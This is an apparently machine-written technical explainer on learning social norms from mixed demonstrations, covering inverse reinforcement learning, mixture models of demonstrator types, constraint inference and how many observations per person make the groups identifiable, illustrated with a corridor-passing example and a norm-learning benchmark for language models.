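# Learning norms from demonstrators who follow different ones: one pooled norm, one per group, or several kept in view

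## What mixed behavioral traces are and what can be learned from them

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning that teach a system a behavior from records of people doing it, instead of from written rules. These methods suit much everyday conduct. Few people could say exactly how close they stand to a stranger in a queue, but they show it every day. Some of this conduct reflects norms, which are rules about what may or must be done that a group shares and upholds by expectation or sanction. A preference, by contrast, is what one individual wants, whether or not others share it.

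A trace, which many researchers call a trajectory, is the recorded sequence of situations and actions of one demonstrator on one occasion. A taxi's GPS log for a single fare is a trace, and so is a student's series of choices in one session with tutoring software. Traces are mixed when they come from demonstrators who do not all follow the same norms and nobody has recorded who follows which. Large collections of behavior are often mixed because it is easier to record what people do than to ask each of them which rule they had in mind.

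### A corridor with two norms

Suppose a robot learns to move through a busy corridor by watching 100 people pass others coming the opposite way. Eighty of them follow the norm "pass on the right" and twenty follow "pass on the left". Because people look at their phones or swerve around a cart, each person keeps to their own norm only 70% of the time, independently on each pass. The robot can see which side a person takes, but not which norm they follow.

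If the learner sees each person pass once, it will see, on average, 62 passes on the right and 38 on the left. The eighty right-norm people account for 56 of the right passes and 24 of the left, and the twenty left-norm people for the other 6 and 14. So most of the left passes, 24 of the 38, are lapses by people whose norm is to pass on the right.

If the robot can recognize people and sees each of them pass three times, it can also count left passes per person. The expected numbers are these:

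| Left passes out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-norm people (80) | 27.4 | 35.3 | 15.1 | 2.2 |
| Left-norm people (20) | 0.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Everyone, rounded | 28 | 39 | 24 | 9 |

Only the bottom row is visible to the robot. The rows above it are what it would like to know.

### Reward functions and how to infer them

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a trace's score is the sum of those numbers. The function is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has one ready for walking politely down a corridor.

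Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The alternative is to copy the actions directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, it may learn that the expert favors roads with higher speed limits, which is useful on other streets too.

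Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with its older counterpart in economics, describes a Google Maps project that learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The project improved global route quality by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

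Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, a problem Ng and Russell already had to deal with. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. Every action is then equally good, so anything the expert did counts as optimal and the learner learns nothing from the behavior.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way out that much of the later work on mixed traces uses. They describe a trace by counting its features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and take its total reward R to be a weighted sum of those counts. The probability of a trace τ is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

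P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trace, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two traces with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trace about 2.7 times as probable. Good behavior is therefore likely but not certain, so the model allows for lapses. The name comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Of all the distributions over traces that match the demonstrators' average feature counts, this one is the most spread out, so it adds no further preference among traces.

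Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded traces most probable. In practice, one starts with trial weights and compares the average feature counts the model predicts with the averages in the data. One then raises the weight of any feature the model predicts too little of and lowers the weight of any it predicts too much of, repeating the process until the two sets of averages agree.

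The corridor example needs only one feature, whether the person passed on the right. If a right pass has reward w and a left pass has reward 0, the model's probability of a right pass is exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1). Matching the 62% in the one-pass record requires w ≈ 0.49. The all-zero reward no longer fits, since it predicts an even split. The same model gives w ≈ 0.85 when fitted only to the right-norm people, who pass on the right 70% of the time, and w ≈ −0.85 when fitted only to the left-norm people.

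The formula in this form holds when the outcome of each action is certain. When chance affects outcomes, the formula must include the probabilities, and Rawat and Rust note that the original version then has a risk-seeking bias, which Ziebart and other colleagues dealt with in a 2010 revision. Some ambiguity about the rewards also remains. Rewards of 5 and 5.49 predict the same passes as rewards of 0 and 0.49, because only the difference matters. The ambiguity is greater in longer tasks, where it can do harm. Rawat and Rust explain how whole families of reward functions can fit the observed behavior equally well but predict different behavior once the environment changes, so a reward that fits this corridor perfectly might mislead the robot on a staircase.

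### Demonstrations and pairwise comparisons

A good deal of the recent evidence about people who disagree comes from a different kind of data. Developers of language models show someone two answers to the same question and record which one that person prefers. The usual model for such pairwise comparisons goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

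P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward one unit higher gives about 73%. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two possible traces, so much of the mathematics of mixed groups applies to both kinds of data.

Evidence from preference ratings carries over less easily to demonstrations. A demonstrator chooses one action from everything possible at the time, while a rater judges two texts that someone else selected. A comparison also records what a person likes, which may not show what that person's group expects of its members. So a result about people who rate chatbot answers is at best a hint about demonstrators, such as people walking down corridors. The two kinds of data are not entirely separate, however. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a dissertation on learning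 from students' and clinicians' records, uses a Bradley–Terry objective to compare expert traces with failed ones.

### From one expert to several types

For the first decade of IRL, most work assumed that a single expert with one fixed reward function had produced all the data. Researchers tended to treat demonstrators as one expert even when there were plainly several. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted what they called the drivers' "collective utility function". On trips held back from the fitting, the model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for a rule that chose the fastest route. Pooling can therefore work, at least among people in the same trade who want much the same thing from a route. But the test scored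 the drivers together, so it could not have shown whether a few of them chose routes by different criteria.

Two groups of researchers dropped the single-expert assumption in 2011. One group, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), allowed each demonstration to come from a different expert or serve a different task in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), their method estimates a separate reward function for each trace and links the estimates only through a shared prior, a common starting assumption about which rewards are plausible. It does not sort similar traces into groups.

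In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) assumed a limited number of intentions, each with its own reward function, and grouped the traces by the intention that best explained them. They point out that earlier work on several experts mostly assumed that everyone had the same intentions and that some people were just less reliable than others. The difference matters a lot for norms, because on the older view the twenty left-norm people in the corridor are simply bad at passing on the right.

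Their main test used a simulated highway. One person drove in four styles, including a "safe" style that avoided both collisions and the roadside, and a "demolition" style that hit every car. The learner then saw some driving in a "student" style, in which the driver avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road, and had to do well by that driver's standards. Grouping the earlier traces first worked better than pooling everything or learning from the new driver alone. They concluded that mixing data from several experts is "undesirable". That is fair for this case, but the case is easy because a single person acted out styles chosen to be far apart. Real populations overlap more, though there is some evidence of distinct groups in them too. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found distinct driving styles in a large set of real GPS traces. Islam predicted students' choices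 in tutoring software better by grouping the demonstrations by their hidden reward functions than by using the other methods of learning from demonstrations in the comparison.

The field now calls this problem multi-intention IRL. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, 2026) defines it as IRL from demonstrations by several experts with different intentions.

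Two terms make the idea precise. A type is an unobserved class of demonstrators who behave by the same reward function or the same norms. A mixture model treats each trace as the product of one of several types, each with its own share of the population. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, write it in the standard way. With K types, population shares π₁ to π_K, and a maximum-entropy model P_k for each type, the probability of a trace is

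P(τ) = π₁P₁(τ) + … + π_K P_K(τ)

For a right pass in the corridor, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, the figure in the one-pass record. The robot has to infer the shares and the separate reward functions from such records. The usual procedure is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which type produced each trace and refitting each type's reward.

The definition involves a choice about what has a type. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues attach the intention to the trace, because the same driver may be heading calmly to the store one day and rushing to a meeting the next. Islam even lets the reward function change partway through a trace. A norm usually belongs to the person, or to the group the person comes from, so someone who learned to pass on the left will mostly do so from one day to the next. The corridor example assumes this, which is why we can learn something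 about a person's norm from three of their passes that we could not learn from single passes by three strangers.

### One norm, several norms, or a distribution

A system with mixed traces can aim at any of three results.

- A **pooled norm** is the single norm that the system learns when it treats all traces as coming from one type.
- **Group norms** are norms that the system learns separately, one for each type.
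- A **distribution over norms** is a set of candidate norms that the system keeps together, along with the probability or population share of each.

In the corridor, the pooled result is a weight of 0.49, a mild tendency to pass on the right. It describes nobody there, since each person passes on the right either 70% or 30% of the time. The group norms are weights of 0.85 and −0.85, which are most useful when the robot can tell which kind of person is approaching. The distribution keeps both weights along with their shares, 80% and 20%, so a robot facing a stranger still has the probability of each norm.

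A model can match the pooled record without matching any group within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of attempts to make language models reflect disagreement among people, gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. Members of one group choose answer A with probability 0.8, and members of the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities reproduces the overall 50% exactly but gets both groups wrong. The example concerns answers to questions, but the same arithmetic applies to behavioral traces.

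Finer groups also leave less data for each estimate. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer people than an estimate for one gender. The left norm in the corridor rests on twenty people, who account for fewer than half of the left passes in the one-pass record.

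## Deciding what the demonstrators share and what may differ

Apart from lapses, people in the corridor example differed only because they followed different norms. In real corridors, they may also differ in preference, skill, strategy or circumstance. One person may keep passing on the left because they like walking by the windows. Another may be bad at guessing which way an oncoming person will step. A third may have worked out that the left side is the quicker way to the stairs, and a fourth may come through at the hour when a delivery cart blocks the right.

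The robot records left passes in every case. An algorithm that clusters people by the side they take will put them all in one group with the followers of the left norm, and the robot will then treat the group's habits as a rule. But while the robot should keep left for someone who expects it to, it should expect the person held up by the cart to pass on the right tomorrow, and it shouldn't copy the clumsy person at all. So before fitting groups, a designer has to decide what all the demonstrators share and what may differ among them.

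### Tests for skill, strategy and circumstance

Chen (2020), in *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, treats differences in strategy and differences in performance as two problems that need separate algorithms. A common way to model performance is to give everyone the same reward function and each person their own reliability, β. In the corridor, with reward w for a right pass, this gives

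P(right) = exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + 1)

If w is positive, a person with β = 0 picks a side at random, and one with a large β almost always passes on the right. No β of zero or more takes the probability of passing on the right below one half. Even someone who follows the norm very badly therefore does so about half the time, and a low β cannot explain a person who does so only 30% of the time. Someone who picks sides at random will pass on the right nine times or fewer out of thirty about 2% of the time, so thirty passes give fairly good evidence and three give hardly any.

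The test also assumes that unskilled people make random errors, but some norms are hard to fulfill. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulated an orchard where three experienced agents followed five norms and a newcomer tried to infer them by watching. One norm obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it had often concluded that the norm didn't exist. It would have learned more by checking whether the farmer was trying to pay.

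A strategy should change when the goal changes. Someone who keeps left to reach the stairs will stop when they are headed for the elevator, while someone following a norm of keeping left will still keep left. Differences in patience can also look like differences in goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward function but have different discount factors, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth about 7.7 now. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth about 3.3. If both people are offered an immediate reward of 6 instead, the patient one waits and the impatient one takes it, even though they have the same reward function.

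The obvious way to test whether a difference comes from circumstances is to watch the same person in different conditions. This requires a record of the conditions, and the norm may also depend on them. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues give the example of a domestic robot for which a privacy norm applies at the bathroom door but not at the kitchen door. Their model has a separate reward function for each norm and a function that estimates from the current context how much each norm counts. It therefore treats a person who switches norms at the bathroom door as one demonstrator, whereas a model without the context might split that person into two types.

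### When each group stays in its own place

Suppose all eighty right-norm people work in the east wing and all twenty left-norm people work in the west wing. The west wing may have a different norm, or there may just be a cart in the way. More recordings of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because the group and the place always change together.

The robot doesn't know whether the two wings share a reward function, so it can't rely on identifiability results that assume they do. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), seeing behavior in two different environments is typically enough to identify the reward function behind it, provided that function is the same in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption for two experts who each act in their own environment.

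Observing even a few people from each wing when they walk through the other would show whether the habit depends on the person or the place. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) examines such a case, the parking of United Nations diplomats in Manhattan. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected them from parking enforcement, and diplomats from countries with high corruption accumulated significantly more unpaid violations than the others. Since they all parked in the same place with the same immunity, Manhattan can't explain the difference. Unpaid violations dropped sharply after the authorities gained the power to confiscate violators' diplomatic plates in 2002, so circumstances mattered as well.

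The diplomats' parking is real behavior, so it is better evidence here than any survey. It is weaker evidence about whether the diplomats differ in their norms or their preferences, because people from the same country may park alike even if no one at home expects them to.

### Norms and preferences

One way to draw that line is by sanctions, the words and actions people use to show approval or disapproval. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats choosing one action over another as normative in a given context when a convention of sanctioning encourages the first or discourages the second. A behavior that people repeat only because it has worked before is a different kind of convention, even if it is widespread.

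Sanctions may be rare, so a learner needs other signs of a norm. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer looks for actions that seem to go against an agent's self-interest. An agent that likes apples but leaves a full tree alone is probably obeying a rule, especially if others leave it alone too. The newcomer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying its current probability for each possible norm by how likely the observed action would be if that norm were in force, then rescaling.

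This worked quickly but produced too many norms. By the end, the newcomer had accepted on average 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the extra norms came from overlapping rules, since a rule about a river that is 40% dirty partly repeats a rule about one that is 30% dirty. Others came from situations that never arose. For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because it had never seen anyone do so. Regular cleaning had kept the river from getting that dirty.

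A norm may also bind only some of the people in view. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of an unfamiliar rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups. They argue that simple statistical inference, without any tribal bias, can explain why people conclude that such a rule applies to only one group. For example, five violations would all come from group A with probability 1/32 if the rule bound two equally large groups that broke it equally often, but with certainty if it bound only group A. The inference fails if the observer never had a chance to see group B's violations.

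### How people separate norms from desires

Tan and Ong's *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports the clearest experiment on how people make these inferences. They proposed that people understand a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in a situation, and a desire as belonging to one person. If so, an observer can combine several strangers' actions into one judgment about the norm, but has to judge each stranger's desires separately.

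Tan and Ong recruited 200 participants in the United States and gave them two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, while Casey watches unnoticed and may or may not ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street in front of Darcy, who has the same choice. Some participants estimated how likely various norms, desires and actions were, and how each depended on the others. Tan and Ong used those estimates to set up five models. Other participants (49 for the trays and 51 for the litter) judged which norms and desires explained what they had seen, and Tan and Ong compared these judgments with the models' inferences. The correlations were as follows.

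| Assumption of the model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms influence actions both directly and by shaping desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires influence actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms influence actions only by shaping desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favor the model in the top row, which has the highest average of the five. Other answers also support it, since participants thought a norm of returning trays made people more likely to want to return one, and more likely to return it even when their desires stayed the same. The litter story also shows why a norm's direct influence on actions matters. In a model where norms work only through desires, Avery's wish to be rid of the paper explains the littering, and the norm remains nearly as probable as before. Participants, however,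 took the littering as evidence against the norm.

The tray story is less convincing. The model with only desires did as well as the favored one, and two others did better. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norm existed, which left little room for learning. The results for both stories come from people's judgments about short stories, so they support the division into shared norms and individual desires only as a description of how people think. They don't show whether a machine that divides traces this way gets the norms right.

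### What a sanction adds

In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely after the violation and more likely again after the onlooker objected. Suppose that a tray norm has a probability of 50%, and that people return their trays 80% of the time if the norm exists and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing one person leave a tray lowers the probability of the norm to 25%. If an onlooker is ten times as likely to object when the norm exists, the objection then raises it to 77%. Seeing someone return a tray instead would raise the probability from 50% to only 67%, so a violation followed by an objection can be better evidence for a norm than compliance.

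Tan and Ong's model has a single norm that applies to both the actor and the onlooker. In a mixed corridor, a complaint is mostly evidence about the person who complains. If everyone were equally willing to object to passes on what they consider the wrong side, the twenty left-norm people would make about 29% of the complaints. That is more than their share of the population, because they see more such passes. But people in the minority may prefer to keep quiet, and then the robot would hear only from the majority.

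A complaint also affects later behavior. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that a sanction, besides influencing its target, shows everyone who sees or hears about it what is normative. Someone who passes on the right after a scolding may therefore still think that the left is the proper side, but a learner that only counts sides will infer that the person has changed type.

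In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn from this kind of evidence. They define a norm as a public division of behavior into what is allowed and what isn't, which the community upholds with visible sanctions. Physical obstacles don't count, so an agent can always break a norm and still finish its task. The benchmark has 50 norms, which they made arbitrary so that models couldn't recall them from training. One allows everyone to move only on even-numbered turns, and another forbids leaving by the left door.

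A model enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing store, where six to ten agents act under one hidden norm. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the model must stop learning and complete new tasks using whatever it has inferred about the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the model finishes the whole task without violating the norm.

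Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, managed this in 55.3% of runs on familiar layouts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.0%. The tasks themselves were easy, since Opus 5 had a task score of 95.7%. Following a norm wasn't the main obstacle either, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Across a random half of the norms, the best human result for each averaged 88%.

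The models were poor at learning from others. Their beliefs improved most after sanctions on their own actions, less after sanctions on another agent's actions, and hardly at all after seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other social groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was itself penalized. People who did the same tasks said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own. Fine-tuning a small model raised its joint success from 0% to 13.7% on norms it had not trained on, but barely changed how much it learned from others.

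That is a problem for learning from demonstration, which consists of watching others. But in another experiment, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the background agents an additional habit that nobody sanctioned. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although it did worse on two of the eight. So at least one model can tell a norm from a shared habit when the sanctions are clear.

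Each NormGym community has one fixed norm. Some of the norms set different rules for different social groups, but shirt colors show who belongs to each group. A score of 100% therefore wouldn't show that a model could tell apart the two norms people follow in the corridor, where nothing marks who follows which.

### A shared task with individual strategies

Designers who know what the demonstrators share can build that knowledge into the model. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, assume that everyone pursues the same task in their own way, as tennis players all want to win but play in different styles. In their method, multi-strategy reward distillation, the reward function for strategy i is

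R_i = R_0 + α_i S_i

Here R_0 is the task reward that all demonstrators share, S_i is the extra reward specific to the strategy, and α_i sets its weight. For each strategy, the method trains an imitator along with a discriminator D_i, which estimates whether an action comes from a demonstrator or from the imitator and bases its estimate on R_i. The rewards are those that maximize

Σ_i [ E_demo(log D_i) + E_imitator(log(1 − D_i)) − α_i E(‖S_i‖) ]

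where E is an average over the actions of the demonstrators, the imitator or, in the last term, the data in general. The first two terms reward the discriminator for telling demonstrators from imitators. The last one penalizes large strategy rewards, which pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R_0.

Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations of 20 ways to balance a pendulum and two ways for a simulated one-legged robot to move forward, hopping and crawling. The task reward they recovered had a correlation with the true reward of 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the robot. For a single reward function fitted to all the demonstrations, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.89. They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot could hit 83% of the balls.

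This is a strong result for separating strategy from goal, but the method requires knowing which strategy each demonstration used. It also assumes that people put the task ahead of their style. People following a norm often do the opposite, for example by waiting in a long queue when they could enter through an unguarded door.

### Shared prohibitions with individual preferences

Shah and colleagues, whose mixture formula appeared earlier, divide things differently. In their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), every type has its own reward weights, but all types obey the same prohibitions. These form a set C of forbidden places, or more exactly states. The method looks for the set C, the weights and the population shares π_k that maximize

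Σ_τ log Σ_k [ π_k exp(R_k(τ)) / Z_k(C) ] · 1_C(τ)

The factor 1_C(τ) is 1 if the trace avoids every forbidden state and 0 otherwise. Z_k(C) is the sum of exp(R_k) over the allowed traces. MOCI estimates the types by expectation-maximization and adds prohibitions one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the total most. It stops when the gain becomes too small.

Suppose there are four equally good routes to a library, each with a probability of 1/4, and one crosses a lawn. If none of 20 people crosses the lawn, forbidding it removes one route from Z and raises the probability of each observed trace to 1/3, an average gain of log(4/3), or about 0.29, per trace. That exceeds the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in one experiment, so MOCI would forbid the lawn. But the average gain would be the same if only three people were observed and none crossed the lawn, which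 would happen by chance 42% of the time. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues found more false prohibitions when they had very few traces.

Their main demonstration used a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. They generated ten traces from a type of demonstrator that likes grass and ten from a type that likes rocks, then shuffled them together without labels. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden because no demonstrator had walked there. This is the same error as the orchard newcomer's rule about the dirty river, and the remedy is again to observe people who have a reason to go to the places they seem to avoid.

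In a separate test, Shah and colleagues compared a version with one type of person to a version with two, over 50 random sets of traces. They scored the inferred prohibitions by F1, which combines the share of inferred prohibitions that are real with the share of real prohibitions that are found. The one-type version averaged 0.891 and the two-type version 0.907, a difference about a tenth as large as the variation between runs. The two-type version explained the traces slightly better, but sorting people into types seems to matter little for finding prohibitions that everyone shares. This makes sense because a shared prohibition leaves the same gap in everyone's traces.

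More importantly, the design prevents MOCI from finding a prohibition that one group follows and another breaks. Forbidding a state gives any trace that visits it a probability of zero, so MOCI considers forbidding only states that no demonstrator visited. If eighty people never cross the lawn because their group forbids it, and twenty cross it every day, MOCI can at best give the eighty a lower reward weight for grass, which turns their norm into a preference. A single lapse by one person has the same effect on a norm that everybody holds.

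### Separate prohibitions for each type

A method that Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, presented in 2023 can represent the lawn correctly. It gives each type z its own function φ(s, a | z), the probability that action a is permissible for that type in situation s. The value for a whole trace is the product over its steps, so one clearly impermissible step is enough to rule the trace out. The method, MMICRL for short, then looks for behavior that minimizes

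−α₁ H(τ) + α₂ H(τ | z)

H is entropy, the measure of spread used in maximum-entropy IRL, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The formula favors behavior that varies a lot over the whole population but little within a type. The behavior must also match the demonstrators' average features, and each type's traces must be sufficiently permissible for that type.

MMICRL sorts whole traces into types, learns the prohibitions of each type, trains an imitator to obey them, and repeats. Qiao and colleagues sort whole traces because different types often act alike at a given moment. A truck and a car drive much the same way on an empty road and differ only when there is a vehicle ahead.

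They tested MMICRL on four simulated robots, each in two types that had to stay out of opposite zones. These are the shares of runs in which the imitators entered a forbidden zone, with the two types separated by a slash:

| Robot | One set of prohibitions for all | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

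The effect of pooling is clearest with the ant. One type never broke its rule, while the other broke its own two times out of three, presumably because the single set of prohibitions was the first type's. MMICRL also recovered after Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the type of 20% of the traces in the first round of training. In a preliminary test with highway data, it learned to imitate one kind of car that stayed at least 20 meters from others and another that mostly stayed at least 40 meters away.

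Separate prohibitions are the natural choice when groups may hold different norms, but they don't settle what a robot should do when one group forbids what another does daily. MMICRL can also mistake two circumstances for two types, as ordinary clustering can, because it sorts traces by the situations people were in and what they did there. Good results can hide this error. Each type's prohibitions are learned only from that type's traces, so accidental gaps are more likely for a small group.

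A deeper difficulty in learning rewards and prohibitions together is that different combinations of the two can explain the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Most methods for inferring prohibitions avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is already known. Under that assumption, a driver who keeps 40 meters away when others keep 20 must be obeying a stricter rule, because the known reward doesn't allow for a driver who just likes more space. In a model like MOCI, with shared prohibitions and individual weights, the same driver has a preference for more space. The distances fit both explanations, so choosing between them would require other evidence, such as whether other drivers of the same kind honk at someone who comes closer.

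## Checking whether the traces can reveal the groups

A robot can record a busy corridor for a year and still be unable to find the people who follow the left norm, depending on what it records about each person. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its parameters exactly. If a model isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't help, although software for fitting groups will usually output groups anyway. Designers should therefore check identifiability before they start recording, while they can still change what the robot keeps.

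### One, two and three passes per person

When the robot sees each person pass once, it learns only that 62% of passes are on the right. The true mixture of 80 right-norm and 20 left-norm people would produce that number, but so would a corridor where each person passes on the right 62% of the time, or one where half the people do so 78% of the time and the other half 46%. The table gives the expected numbers out of 100 people.

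| Population | One pass: right, left | Two passes: 0, 1, 2 on the left | Three passes: 0, 1, 2, 3 on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 62% | 62, 38 | 38, 47, 14 | 24, 44, 27, 5 |
| 80 at 70%, 20 at 30% | 62, 38 | 41, 42, 17 | 28, 39, 24, 9 |
| 50 at 78%, 50 at 46% | 62, 38 | 41, 42, 17 | 29, 37, 26, 8 |

With one pass each, the three populations look the same, and they would still look the same with a million people.

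Two passes per person are enough to show that people differ. In the true population, two passes are on different sides 42% of the time if the same person made both, and 47.12% of the time if different people did. If everyone were alike, these rates would be equal. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between them is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement. To calculate persistent disagreement, count a right pass as 1 and a left pass as −1, average each person's passes, and take the variance of these averages across the population. Right-norm people average 0.4 and left-norm people −0.4, and the variance is 0.1024. Half of that is 0.0512, the difference between 47.12% and 42%.

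However, two passes don't show what the groups are. The 80/20 and 50/50 populations have identical numbers in the middle column, although nobody in the 50/50 population has much of a habit of passing on the left. Its second group picks sides almost at random. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) uses the same case, two types with two trials each, to show how badly this ambiguity affects estimates, and contrasts it with five trials.

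With three passes, the robot can work out both types. Call their probabilities of passing on the right a and b. These are the two solutions of x² − sx + t = 0, where s = a + b and t = ab. Since the equation holds for each person's own probability, it also holds on average over everyone, and it still holds if we first multiply it by x. The averages of x, x² and x³ are the shares of people who pass on the right once out of one, twice out of two and three times out of three, which are 0.62, 0.41 and 0.2798. This gives two equations:

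0.41 − 0.62s + t = 0

0.2798 − 0.41s + 0.62t = 0

The solution is s = 1 and t = 0.21, so a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The first type's share must then be 80% for right passes to make up 62% overall.

That calculation uses exact averages, which a real sample doesn't provide. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people differ at all, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the robot would need roughly 520 people with two passes each, or 175 with three. Telling the 80/20 population from the 50/50 one with three passes each would take more than 2,000 people, because the expected numbers differ by at most two in a hundred. So the 100 people in the corridor are too few for a reliable answer, even though the model is identifiable. Even exact knowledge of the types would leave some doubt about which one a given person belongs to.

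### The general rule

A mixture of K types making a two-way choice has 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K probabilities and K − 1 shares, because the shares sum to one. If x is a person's probability of choosing the first option, observing m choices per person gives only the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵐ, which *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes as the first m moments. So K types need at least 2K − 1 repeated choices per person, or three for two types, five for three and seven for four.

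Counting unknowns shows only that fewer than 2K − 1 choices can't be enough. The proof that 2K − 1 are enough goes back to the statistician Henry Teicher. *Mixtures of Experts Models* credits his 1961 paper, while Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, credit his 1963 paper. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites the 1963 paper and a 1964 paper by Blischke for the full "if and only if" result.

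The rule covers more than repeated two-way choices. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2K − 1 observations per person are enough for any kind of observation, and that for every K, 2K − 2 are too few for some mixtures. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) shows that the threshold also holds for a set of different choices, provided that each of them separates all the types. One pass in the corridor, one wait at the elevator and one turn at the coffee machine could therefore replace three passes.

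Richer observations can reduce the number needed per person. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that three are enough if the types are linearly independent, meaning that no type's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. With a two-way choice, at most two types can be linearly independent. But if the robot records one of four outcomes, for example by noting which side a person takes and whether they slow down, it could identify six types from four observations per person, barring coincidences. A two-way choice would require eleven.

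All these results assume that one person's choices are independent once we know their type. If the robot films someone three times in five minutes while a cart blocks the right side, the three left passes will look like strong evidence of a left norm. Three left passes on different days would be much better evidence.

### Why linking matters more than adding people

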